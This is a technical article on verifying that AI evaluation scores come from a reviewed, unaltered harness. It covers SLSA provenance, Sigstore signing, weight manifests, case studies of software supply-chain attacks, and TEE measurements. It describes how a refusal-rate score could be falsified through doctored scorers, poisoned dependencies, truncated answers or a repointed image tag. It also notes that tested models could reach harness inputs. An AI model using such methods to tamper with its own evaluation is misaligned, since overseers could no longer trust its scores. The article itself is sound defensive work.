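A build record can show which commit an image came from, but not whether anyone reviewed that commit. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source track to address this gap. Level 1 requires a version control system. At level 2, the code host (GitHub, for example) must preserve the history of each protected branch and record who changed it and when. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, such as automatic tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, and if the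 author edits the change after approval, someone must review it again.

Level 4's two-person review would stop a single employee from quietly changing the example harness's scorer. But the organisation that owns the repository decides who counts as trusted, so both people may work for the company whose model is under test. SLSA lists three related threats that it does not address: two reviewers who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, and a harmful change that looks harmless. An organisation may also let an automated tool, such as SLSA's example of the dependency updater Dependabot, merge changes without two-person review. A lockfile update could then replace the library that parses the model's answers without anyone reviewing the change.

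The code host reports the level in a verification summary, a short signed statement that someone has checked an item against a policy. The summary lists the verifier, the time, the policy, whether the item passed or failed, and the levels it reached. The current text lists source levels only up to 3, although the track goes up to 4, which is apparently an oversight. Organisations can add their own properties under a reserved prefix, so a repository could report that an outside expert had approved every change to the scorer. SLSA does not define these properties, so the organisation would have to document what they mean.

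An auditor can use the same format to vouch for an image. If the developer keeps the harness's source private, they can still show it to the auditor, along with the full build provenance. The auditor checks both and signs a summary whose subject is the image digest. An outsider can then match the digest and verify the auditor's signature without seeing the source. They still have to trust the auditor's judgement, and they need to read the policy to know what the auditor checked. A harness that counts garbled answers as refusals would still meet a policy of "build level 3". For an evaluation, a useful policy would require that a named person has read the scorer at a given commit.

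### Short-lived identities and a public log

Traditional signing relies on a private key that the signer must protect for years. If someone steals it, they can sign false statements until the owner notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to an account or a build workflow. For the example harness, signing works as follows:

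1. The build platform gives the signing job a token that identifies the repository, workflow and commit.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the provenance statement, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

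A verifier who checks the signature a year later will find that the certificate has expired, as expected. The verifier then checks that the log entry's timestamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

Rekor is a transparency log, an append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. It does not check whether a statement is true, but a false statement leaves a public trace. This helps only if someone monitors the log. The owner of the harness repository can look for unexpected entries in its name, and an auditor can check whether the same workflow signed several different images for one release.

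Sigstore also shifts the verifier's trust to the build platform, which must issue accurate tokens, and to Fulcio, which must check them. Anyone who can run the right workflow in the right repository can get a genuine certificate. The separation at build level 3 matters because, if the job that runs the build steps can request a certificate, a malicious build tool could request one too and sign a false statement with it.

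### Checking the statement

The auditor needs the image, the signed statement and a list of expected values, which should come from the auditor or the code reviewer. SLSA allows the producer to define these values. That is reasonable for a software library, but a developer who wants a high score should not choose the values used to check the image. The auditor then makes five comparisons, most of which a tool such as slsa-verifier can automate.

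1. **Signature.** The auditor verifies the envelope's signature, the certificate and the log entry. Without this step, the developer could have typed the statement by hand.
2. **Builder.** The auditor looks up the signer and the builder identity in a list of platforms they trust, with the highest level they accept from each. A platform can claim level 3 and still get only level 2 from a cautious auditor. This check exposes a correct-looking build on a machine that the developer controls.
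3. **Source repository and commit.** The repository must be the official one and not a copy with an altered scorer. The commit must be the one the reviewer read.
4. **Parameters.** The build type and external parameters must match the expected values. SLSA recommends rejecting any parameter the verifier does not recognise, because an extra setting could, for instance, switch the harness to a more lenient scorer.
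5. **Digest.** The subject's digest must equal that of the image that actually ran. Otherwise the developer could present honest provenance for one image and run another.

SLSA's table of values to compare includes the repository but not the commit. This suits general software, where most users will accept any official version. An evaluation needs a stricter rule because a score depends on a specific version of the scorer, and a reviewer has vouched for a specific commit. The auditor should therefore compare the commit too, even if the standard tool does not require it.

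Checking dependencies is optional in SLSA. An auditor of the example harness could reasonably start with the packages that handle the model's answers and stop before checking how the compiler itself was built.

### Signed test results

in-toto also has a predicate type for test results. Its main field has three possible values: passed, warned or failed. The predicate also refers to the configuration of the test, and can include a link to the run and lists of the individual tests with each outcome.

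This format suits ordinary software tests better than AI evaluations, because it has no field for a score. A refusal rate of 94 percent would have to become a pass or a fail, and whoever set the threshold would determine which. The example harness could avoid this by treating each prompt as a test. The statement would list 470 prompt identifiers as passed and 30 as failed, and anyone could compute the 94 percent without seeing the confidential prompts. The subject would be the model, identified by a hash of its weights, and the configuration would contain the digests of the harness image and the prompt set. Alternatively, evaluators could agree on a new predicate type with fields for scores and sampling settings.

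At least one tool, insideLLMs, already signs whole evaluation runs. Its guide, *Verifiable Evaluation*, describes commands that take the folder of a completed run, write statements about it in the envelope format that in-toto uses, and sign them with Sigstore. Because the tool starts from a completed run, someone who controls the computer could edit the model's answers before signing. The guide's example of an identity check also names only GitHub's token service, so anyone with a GitHub workflow could pass it. An auditor would need to specify the repository and workflow too. The guide is on one developer's site and mentions no users, so insideLLMs is better treated as a demonstration than as an established tool.

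If a developer signs a statement that model X refused 470 of 500 prompts, an outsider can conclude that the developer made this claim about these exact weights and that nobody has altered it since. If the signature is in a public log, the claim also existed by the date of the entry. This partly solves the dating problem for published scores, though the run could be much older than the entry. The signature doesn't prove that the model refused 470 prompts, or that this was the only run.

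An independent auditor's signature supports the same conclusions, and the auditor has less reason to cheat. A hardware attestation can also tie the score to the image, whose provenance leads back to the reviewed commit. Without these other records, a signature on a score only keeps the signer from later denying that they reported it.

### Signing the model's weights

A score also needs a reliable link to the model under test. *Signing ML Artifacts*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, recommends that developers sign their models. A large model consists of many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. Separate signatures for each file could become inconsistent, so CoSAI proposes one signed manifest that lists a hash for every file.

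To verify a model, the user checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the list in the manifest. For very large files, the manifest can list hashes of portions, so that a computer can hash several portions at once. The signer can also compute a root hash over the whole list, a single value that other records can use to identify the model. OpenSSF maintains a library that produces these signatures and plans to add support for signed provenance.

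If the example harness identifies the weights by this root hash, an outsider can compare that hash with the one in the developer's signed manifest and confirm that the test covered the released model. CoSAI recommends checking as close as possible to use, ideally just before loading the files into memory, which also suits an evaluation. The method doesn't work if the harness reaches the model over the internet, as is common for commercial models, because the harness has no access to the weights. The server that runs the model would then need a hardware attestation of its own.

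CoSAI's paper distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance, and any other property, such as a benchmark score. It goes too far when it suggests that a signed score can assure users that the model performs above a threshold. Elsewhere it says more carefully that the user decides whether to trust the signer and withdraws that trust if a claim turns out to be false. The threat of losing trust works best as a deterrent for public benchmarks, which anyone can rerun. With 500 confidential prompts, only the auditor could catch a false score.

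### What existing harnesses publish

Some widely used harnesses already publish signed statements for their Python packages, largely because PyPI, the main public index of such packages, has made this easy. According to PyPI (2024), a project gets these statements by default if it publishes from GitHub Actions with PyPI's standard tool and Trusted Publishing, which uses the workflow's identity instead of a stored password. Sigstore credits Google's open-source security team and Trail of Bits with the work.

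*The Language Model Evaluation Harness* by Gao, Tow, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) is one project that benefits. The research group EleutherAI maintains it, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard uses it, and its developers report that dozens of organisations use it internally. PyPI's page for the preview version 0.5.0.dev1 shows an in-toto statement for each of the two package files. The page lists each file's digest, the repository, the commit, the workflow file and an entry number in Sigstore's log. It also records that the workflow ran on GitHub's machines, not the project's own. Google's *LMEval*, a smaller evaluation framework, has a similar statement for version 0.11.4.

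These are PyPI's "publish" statements, which contain less than SLSA provenance. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes them as minimal and explains that PyPI accepts both types. A publish statement shows which workflow uploaded the file. It has no list of build parameters or dependencies, and the workflow could in principle upload a file that someone built elsewhere. An auditor can close part of this gap by reading the workflow file at the recorded commit. The documentation for *pypi-attestations 0.0.27* gives a command that checks a package against an expected repository:

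```
pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository <EleutherAI's repository> \
  pypi:lm_eval-0.5.0.dev1-py3-none-any.whl
```

The auditor still has to compare the commit separately.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a framework with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, had no such record in the spring of 2026. PyPI's page for version 0.3.225, from 23 May, shows no signed statement and states that the institute did not use Trusted Publishing. The package-scanning site depscope lists version 0.3.246, from July, as uploaded with an API token, a stored credential that would let a thief upload a false release. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 46 further releases between 23 May and 26 September, so the institute may have changed its practice since July.

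The missing statement is not evidence of a problem with Inspect. Its code is public and the package is mostly readable Python, so an auditor can unpack a release and compare it with the repository. Signed statements would let every user automate this check, and a project already on GitHub could probably add them with a modest change to its release process.

Even perfect provenance for a package covers only one part of an evaluation image. Inspect's package, for example, specifies many of its dependencies only by minimum version. A developer who builds the example harness on Inspect or EleutherAI's package would still have to pin the dependency versions in a lockfile and publish separate provenance for the finished image.

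## SolarWinds, XZ Utils and later attacks: what each check catches

Five attacks on widely used software between 2020 and 2026 provide a good test of three checks: an independent rebuild, a SLSA level 3 provenance statement and a source code review. The rebuild would have worked best, but only if it started from a reviewed commit.

### SolarWinds: a clean repository and a tampered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. The company dates the first intrusion into its development environment to 4 September 2019, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The intruders later put a program called SUNSPOT on a build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes how the program worked:

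1. Every second, SUNSPOT looked for running copies of MsBuild, Microsoft's build tool, and read their memory to see whether they were building Orion.
2. If so, it checked the hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, to make sure the attackers' version would fit.
3. It saved a copy of the original and put the attackers' version, which contained a backdoor, in its place before the compiler read it.
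4. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file.

The attackers also switched off compiler warnings around their code to keep it out of the build logs. The repository never contained the backdoor, and according to *Attestable builds*, only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the change.

Customers couldn't have rebuilt Orion because they didn't have its source code. SolarWinds, or an auditor with access to the code, could have found the backdoor by rebuilding Orion and comparing the two builds, but only on a separate machine. A second build on the infected server would have contained the same backdoor.

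### XZ Utils: a build file missing from the repository

In March 2024, Andres Freund noticed that ssh logins on a Debian system had become slow, taking about 0.8 seconds in one test instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a library in XZ Utils, a package that many Linux systems use. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The line that activated this code was in a build file that existed only in the published release archives.

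When a packager built the library from the archive, that line ran a script hidden in one of the test files. The script changed the build so that the finished library contained a backdoor affecting ssh servers. The extra file did not look suspicious because, as *Attestable builds* explains, maintainers of such projects commonly add generated build files to their archives.

### Three attacks from 2026

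**LiteLLM** is a Python library that gives programs a common interface to many AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for passwords and cloud credentials. The attackers had apparently bypassed the official build process and left the repository untouched.

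In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's CEO and CTO, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame Trivy, a security scanner that the build process ran without pinning its version. A compromised copy of Trivy could read the stored PyPI credentials because every build step shared one environment. This account comes from the first few days of the investigation and may be incomplete.

**TanStack** publishes JavaScript libraries on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) and the project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), describe the same three steps:

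1. The attacker proposed a change from a fork, their own copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the official repository's privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, and the release workflow later loaded them.
3. During the release, the planted code took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages with valid signed provenance.

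The provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

**Red Hat** suffered a similar attack three weeks later. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counts 96 malicious versions of 32 npm packages, all with valid provenance. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised by malware in a code-editor extension. The attacker created short-lived branches in three repositories and rewrote the release workflow on each. npm accepted the resulting packages because it checked the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, notes that the malicious commits bypassed code review.

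### What the three checks would have shown

The table assumes that each project's builds were reproducible and that someone applied each check before using the software.

| Attack | Independent rebuild | SLSA level 3 statement | Source review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Mismatch, if done on a clean machine | Level 3 isolation would have hindered the attack, but a compromised platform could sign a false record | Nothing wrong in the repository |
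| XZ Utils | Match from the archive, backdoor included; mismatch from the repository | An accurate record of a build from the poisoned archive | Unexplained test files, but not the line that activated them |
| LiteLLM | Mismatch | No statement for the malicious files | Nothing wrong in the repository |
| TanStack | Mismatch | Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache | An unsafe workflow, but no malicious code |
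| Red Hat | Probable match from the malicious commit; mismatch from the reviewed one | An accurate record of a malicious commit | Nothing wrong on the main branch; a rewritten workflow on the attacker's branches |

Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor. In the formula d = H(B(c, e)), the archive takes the place of the commit c, so the build B turns malicious input into a malicious library, and every honest rebuilder gets the same digest. A rebuild from the repository would have left out the line that activated the backdoor, and the digests would have differed. If the attacker had committed that line too, the two rebuilds would have matched, and a reviewer would have had to notice it.

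The script added the backdoor only when a Debian or RPM package was being built on a 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux system with particular build tools. Freund suspects that the packaging requirement was meant to hinder investigators. Compiling the archive by hand would have produced a clean library, while rebuilding it in a copy of Debian's build environment would have reproduced the backdoor.

A level 3 platform would have recorded the Red Hat builds just as accurately, because the attacker's malicious commit changed the build instructions, not the platform. An auditor who checked only the repository and the workflow's name would have accepted the packages. Comparing the recorded commit with the reviewed one would have exposed them.

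That comparison might not have helped with TanStack, where the provenance pointed to the legitimate main branch. Several reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance, but SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at level 2. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its specification, but it is right that level 3 rules out this kind of cache poisoning. An auditor who required level 3 would have rejected the packages if they knew npm's actual level, but accepted them if they relied on those reports.

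Developers can currently reach level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. The auditor then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

SUNSPOT survived restarts through a scheduled task on the SolarWinds build server. SLSA Level 3's fresh build environments would have removed an implant left by an earlier build. But attackers who controlled the build platform could have added SUNSPOT to every fresh environment, and the platform would then have signed a record naming the clean commit. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make such an attack more difficult. *Attestable builds* argues that building inside a TEE would have prevented or greatly hindered both the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks.

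A verifier that required a signed provenance statement from LiteLLM's official workflow would have rejected the malicious uploads. But a missing statement is a warning only if a project normally provides one, and LiteLLM's genuine releases probably had none either, because the project was still publishing with stored credentials.

After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the matching commits and found no tampering. The PyPI package and the Docker image numbered 1.81.15 came from different commits, so a version number alone doesn't reliably identify a commit.

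### Compilers that reinsert a backdoor

Source review assumes that the compiler translates the source faithfully. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how an attacker could break this assumption:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both changes to any new compiler it builds.
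3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who later reads the compiler's source will find nothing wrong, and rebuilding it with the existing compiler produces another compromised compiler. An ordinary reproducible build doesn't detect this, because all the rebuilders use the same compiler and get the same compromised output.

David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Let s be the source of the suspect compiler A, let T be the second compiler, and let X(s) be the result of compiling s with compiler X. The tester first builds A₁ = T(s). A₁ and A contain different bytes because T generates different machine code, but A₁ should behave as s specifies. The tester then builds A₂ = A₁(s) and compares A₂ with A.

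If A has no backdoor, is deterministic, and was built by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, A₂ and A will be identical. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, A₂ and A will differ. T may have other faults, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't insert the same backdoor. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way.

A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source, which can run to millions of lines. Checking the compiler should be a low priority for most evaluation harnesses. None of the five attacks needed a compromised compiler, because the attackers found easier targets.

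### What an attacker would target in the example harness

Someone who wants to falsify a score can make a much smaller change than these attackers did. TanStack's malicious packages contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes, which a rebuilder would notice even among many harmless differences. In the example harness, scoring 10 of the 500 answers differently would raise the refusal rate from 94 to 96 percent. Unlike the XZ backdoor, that change would not slow down logins, so an auditor can't count on discovering it by accident.

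Outside attackers could target the inputs below, and so could developers who want a better score. Models under test acted on outside software systems in 2026, so these inputs must also be out of the models' reach.

- **Python packages.** The harness installs ready-made files from package maintainers, much as Linux distributions used the XZ archive. Hashes in the lockfile prevent later substitution, but a developer who created the lockfile during LiteLLM's 40 bad minutes could have pinned a malicious version. Dholakia and Jaff plan a waiting period before adopting new versions, which would reduce this risk. One of the malicious versions also contained a `.pth` file, a type of file that can run code whenever Python starts. An auditor who checks only the packages that handle the model's answers could miss code that alters the scorer from an unrelated package.
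- **Build tools and caches.** Trivy was only a scanner, but it gave attackers the means to publish a false release. The developer should pin such tools by digest, keep publishing credentials away from them and build releases without a shared cache.
- **Workflow files and the Dockerfile.** Changing these can replace the scorer without touching its source, as the Red Hat attacker's rewritten workflow shows.
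- **Links to code on GitHub.** TanStack's malware fetched a commit through an address that named the official repository, although the commit existed only in a fork. GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original project's address. A dependency with an official-looking address and a fixed commit may therefore contain code that the project never accepted.
- **Test data in the repository.** The XZ attacker hid code in files that reviewers had little reason to open. Sample answers for testing a scorer could serve the same purpose, so the build should not have access to them.
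- **The scorer and its settings.** A developer doesn't need to hide anything here. They could openly commit a short limit on answer length, which would cut off some replies before the harmful part and make them look like refusals. A rebuild would match, and SLSA states that it does not address producers who intend harm, so detecting this depends on a reviewer who understands how the limit affects the score.

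## From a rebuilt image to an expected measurement: Signal and MobileCoin

An auditor who has rebuilt the example harness knows its image digest, but a TEE reports a measurement that covers more than the image. The auditor therefore has to compute the expected measurement from the rebuilt files. The messaging app Signal and the payment network MobileCoin both publish source code and build tools that let outsiders try to do this. Both have relied mainly on Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, called an enclave. Many newer TEEs protect a whole virtual machine (VM), which has more parts to account for.

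### Rebuilding the two enclaves

Signal's contact discovery service finds which people in a user's address book also use Signal. In Signal's *Technology preview* of the service, the developers wrote that they did not want people to have to trust them, and proposed that users' apps verify the code on the servers. An outsider can check this in three steps:

1. Rebuild the enclave from the published source.
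2. Compute its MRENCLAVE, which is SGX's name for the measurement.
3. Compare the result with the value written into the source code of Signal's app.

The app compares that value with the one in the server's signed quote. But Signal chose the value the app expects, so the only way to check that it matches the source code is to rebuild the image.

The security firm Trail of Bits examined the first step in January 2024. Its *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* describes an engineer's attempt to rebuild Signal's original contact discovery enclave, in which both the Docker and the Debian instructions failed. The build also fixed its Debian packages by version but not by hash, and downloaded the source of Intel's software development kit (SDK) without checking it. Signal replaced the service shortly afterwards. The engineer read the new service's build without running it and found that it still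 installed packages over the network.

MobileCoin instead supplied a prebuilt Docker image containing the build tools. Everyone who uses it has the same compiler, which makes a matching enclave much more likely. But the image is hundreds of megabytes, and Trail of Bits expected that rebuilding it from its own Dockerfile would give a different digest, so rebuilders have to trust MobileCoin's copy. In *docker-rust-sgx-base*, MobileCoin recommends referring to the build image by hash, which ensures that rebuilders use the same image but doesn't make its contents easier to audit.

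### Intel's prebuilt components

Enclaves also contain code from Intel's SDK, and their quotes depend on Intel's own "quoting enclave", which signs them. Intel published a build for the SDK and its enclaves that uses Nix inside a Docker container. Trail of Bits reproduced the output but found that the build proved little:

- It did not pin the Docker image or the hashes of the SDK's source.
- To build Intel's enclaves, it downloaded a precompiled SDK installer without checking its hash.
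- It picked dependencies by hand from a store of prebuilt files.
- It ran in a Nix development shell, which lacks the sandbox of a normal Nix build.

The engineer then helped finish an existing effort to add the SDK to Nixpkgs, Nix's public package collection. An ordinary Nix build can now produce the SDK from source, and Trail of Bits published a repository that builds Intel's sample enclaves this way. Signal or MobileCoin could adopt the method, but their enclaves are far more complex than Intel's samples.

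### What has replaced these procedures

Signal has retired the services whose instructions promised a reproducible build. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, has a copy of the retirement notice for the earlier contact discovery service, and Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*, a system for recovering lost keys with a PIN, became read-only in October 2023. For the current contact discovery service, a fork's copy of Signal's *CDSI (Contact Discovery Service on Icelake)* gives a command that creates an enclave release and tells developers to commit the resulting files. It doesn't explain how to rebuild a release and compare it with those files. An outsider could make that comparison, but would have to work out the procedure.

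*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Signal's newer key-recovery system, which splits each user's secret between SGX on Microsoft Azure, AMD's SEV-SNP on Google Cloud and Nitro on AWS, so an attacker would have to break all three. The app contains the accepted measurements for each platform and connects only if the server reports a match. An outsider who wants to check the whole system therefore has to compute three kinds of measurement. Signal's *SecureValueRecovery2* has a single `make` command that builds the SGX enclave in Docker, and a separate folder for the VM disk image.

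A new app release takes about 90 days to reach all users, so Signal runs the old and new enclaves side by side for that long. An evaluation harness doesn't need this overlap, because it has no user secrets to move.

MobileCoin's *Releases* lists the measurement of each enclave on its test network for version 6.1.1, so anyone who rebuilds one can check their result against the official value. However, nobody seems to have published a rebuild of Signal's or MobileCoin's current enclaves, so it is unclear whether an outsider would get the official measurements.

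Even a perfect match would not have protected Signal's users from two serious bugs in the current contact discovery enclave, because the vulnerable enclave was the published one and its measurement was correct. According to the news site CyberInsider, researchers at V12 showed that a malicious server operator could use either bug to extract the enclave's private key and decrypt users' queries. Signal has fixed both bugs. CyberInsider reports that the fixes did not rely on an app update, which is puzzling because a patched enclave has a new measurement, and an app with only the old value would reject it.

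### Computing an SGX measurement

SGX builds the measurement as it loads the enclave into memory:

1. The processor starts a SHA-256 hash with the enclave's total size and the size of the area where it saves a thread's state during an interruption.
2. For each page of 4,096 bytes, it adds the page's position within the enclave, its type and its permissions (whether the enclave may read, write or execute it).
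3. It adds the page's contents in 16 pieces of 256 bytes, each with its position.
4. When the last page is in place, it finishes the hash and fixes the result as MRENCLAVE.

The enclave's hash depends on its code and on the developer's settings for the size of the heap (the program's working memory), the size of each thread's stack and the number of threads. Trail of Bits writes that the hash changes only if the enclave's code changes, but doubling a heap from one megabyte to two adds 256 pages, so the same program gets a different measurement. A rebuilder therefore needs the exact settings file as well as the source.

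The hash does not include the developer's signature, so an outsider can sign a rebuilt enclave with a throwaway key and still get the official measurement. A contributor to Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX, proposed checking the network's enclaves this way. The hash also leaves out the debug setting, which allows the machine's operator to read the enclave's memory. The quote includes this setting separately, and the verifier has to check it.

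None of this requires an SGX processor. According to the documentation for auditee, an open-source checking tool, Intel's signing program can compute the measurement from the enclave file. Auditee rebuilds an enclave and prints the measurements of the developer's file and the rebuilt one, along with the value reported by the hardware if the user has it. It was written for an older scheme in which Intel verified every quote, and Signal has since moved to a newer one.

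### From one program to a whole virtual machine

If the example harness runs in a VM, the auditor needs a reference value for everything that starts before the harness. Secret Network's *Full verification* tells outsiders to build four files for this: the firmware, the kernel, a small initial file system that gets the machine started, and the root file system, which holds everything else. The reference value must also cover the boot parameters, a line of text the kernel reads as it starts, because changing that line could load a different disk.

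The root file system is usually too large to hash at launch, so a common solution is to put a root hash of the whole disk in the boot parameters. The kernel then checks each block against this hash when reading the block, so a measurement of the parameters also covers the disk and any container image stored on it.

**AWS Nitro** makes the calculation easy. Its command-line tool converts a container image into an enclave image file and prints the expected measurements:

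```
nitro-cli build-enclave --docker-uri refusal-harness:1.0 \
  --output-file harness.eif
```

AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* explains the three values, each a SHA-384 hash. PCR0 covers the whole enclave image file, PCR1 the kernel and start-up data, and PCR2 the application. If someone changes only the scorer, PCR0 and PCR2 change while PCR1 stays the same, so the auditor knows where to look. The operator chooses the memory and number of processors later, without affecting the three values.

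The conversion tool is an input to the build, so AWS runs a fixed version of it in a container pinned by digest. This may not be enough. The bank Monzo points out in *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* that nothing prevents the tool from downloading files as it runs, and a change in such a file would change the measurement. A change in Docker also once broke Monzo's enclave builds, and the bank now uses its own tool.

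**AMD SEV-SNP** produces a single launch measurement. The processor starts with an empty value L and updates it for each page that the host loads:

L′ = SHA-384(L ‖ H(page) ‖ type ‖ permissions ‖ address)

The symbol ‖ means concatenation, and H is again SHA-384. The pages include the firmware and the starting register contents of each virtual processor, so the measurement depends on both the number of virtual processors and the processor model.

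Kernel files can enter the measurement indirectly. The host puts hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the boot parameters in a page that the processor measures, and the firmware refuses to start files that don't match. Alternatively, the developer can pack all three into one file, as Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP expected launch measurement verification* recommends. A tool described in enclaive's *Get Firmware Measurement* computes the expected value before launch:

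```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus=4 --vcpu-type=EPYC-v4 \
  --ovmf=OVMF.fd --kernel=vmlinuz --initrd=initrd.img \
  --append="<boot parameters with the root hash>"
```

According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the VM's owner can also supply the expected measurement at launch, and the processor stops the VM from starting if the actual one differs.

Google Cloud does not measure the kernel this way. According to its *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the SEV-SNP measurement covers the firmware and the virtual processors, but not the kernel or the disk. A virtual TPM, which is a security chip imitated in software, records those instead, and the AMD hardware does not sign its reports. Two VMs with different harnesses could therefore have identical launch measurements.

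| | AWS Nitro | SEV-SNP with kernel hashes | SEV-SNP on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Not in PCR0 to PCR2 | Launch measurement | Launch measurement |
| Kernel and boot parameters | PCR0 and PCR1 | Launch measurement | Virtual TPM |
| Harness on the disk | PCR0 and PCR2 | Launch measurement, through the root hash | Not in the launch measurement |
| Number of processors | No effect | Changes the measurement | Changes the measurement |
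| Who signs | AWS | AMD's processor | AMD's processor, except for the virtual TPM |

On Google Cloud, Intel's TDX is a better choice for the example harness. It has separate hardware registers for the boot loader and for the kernel and its parameters, so the signed quote covers more of the software. The values in these registers can still be trusted only if the firmware records them correctly.

### Firmware that outsiders can and cannot rebuild

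FOSDEM's slides list AWS's firmware for ordinary VMs as a good example of a reproducible build. But according to *The verification spectrum*, AWS modifies the customer's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch. If so, an outsider who rebuilt both the firmware and the disk still couldn't verify the tool's changes. The guide is anonymous and cites no source for this claim or for its claim that nobody can rebuild Azure's firmware, so an auditor should ask the providers before relying on either.

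With Nitro enclaves, AWS's hypervisor, the software that separates VMs on a machine, produces and signs the measurements. The auditor can compute PCR0 independently but has to trust AWS to report it honestly, whereas on SEV-SNP, AMD's processor signs the measurement.

Google publishes the firmware file but not a way to rebuild it. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes a signed record for each release, with a separate expected measurement for each number of virtual processors. On TDX, the expected value depends on the amount of memory instead. An auditor can download the firmware, hash it, and use Google's sample code to see how the measurements are derived from it. This confirms that the VM runs the firmware Google endorsed, but it doesn't show what Google built that firmware from. Google starts each new VM with the latest firmware, so an auditor should save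 the file and its signed record when the evaluation runs.

Some smaller companies do offer rebuildable firmware. The hosting company VPSBG publishes instructions for rebuilding the firmware in its "Measured Boot" option, though its other VMs use different firmware. An evaluator who can choose where to run the harness could prefer such a provider, or AWS, to one with closed firmware.

### When the virtual machine downloads the harness

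Even with open firmware and a measured disk, the harness can escape the measurement. Suppose the disk contains no harness, only a start-up script with this line:

```
docker run registry.example/refusal-harness:v1.0
```

This design lets the developer release a new harness without rebuilding the VM. The measurement covers the script, including the tag `refusal-harness:v1.0`, but not the image that the tag points to. A developer could point the tag at a doctored image, start the VM, collect a score of 96 percent and point the tag back, and every hardware check would pass. In the formula r = M(d, f), the reference value r no longer depends on the image digest d, only on the firmware and operating system f.

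The remedy is to pin the image by digest:

```
docker run registry.example/refusal-harness@sha256:<image digest>
```

Changing the digest now changes the disk's root hash and therefore the measurement. It no longer matters who controls the registry. The line containing the digest has to be on the measured disk or in the measured boot parameters. Many cloud VMs instead receive their start-up commands from the operator at launch, outside the measurement, so the operator could supply a different digest. The VM must also prevent the operator from logging in and starting another container by hand.

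This fix gives each harness release a new reference value, even if only one line of the scorer has changed. To keep the VM's measurement constant, a developer can put the harness digest in a separate signed field. SEV-SNP has one called HOST_DATA, which the host fills in at launch and the processor copies into its report. *Verifiable Foundations*, from the cryptographic key management company Turnkey, describes a similar arrangement in which the measurement identifies a small open-source operating system and a manifest included with the hardware attestation identifies the application running on it.

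Either arrangement requires the measured software to read the field or manifest and refuse to run any program other than the one specified there. The verifier also has to make two comparisons, one for the VM and one for the harness. A verifier who checked only the launch measurement would accept a doctored harness, even though that harness's digest was in the signed report.

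## Apple Private Cloud Compute: publishing every production image

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that need a larger model than the user's device can run. The model has to process each request in plain text, so encryption alone cannot keep the request private from the server. Apple therefore restricts which software can decrypt requests, and promises to publish every production image of that software. Few people will ever rebuild an image or compute a reference value, so Apple leaves the comparison to the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac, which checks each server's software before sending it any data. PCC launched in 2024 and is probably the largest system in use that works this way.

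### How a device refuses an unlisted image

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's introduction to the design, describes this sequence:

1. Apple enters the measurements of all the code in a new release in a public transparency log.
2. Apple publishes the binary images within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first.
3. When a PCC server starts, its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed, and produces a signed report of that code's measurements.
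4. The user's device verifies the server's certificate and looks for the measurements in the log.
5. If they match a logged release, the device encrypts the key to the user's request so that only approved servers can decrypt it.

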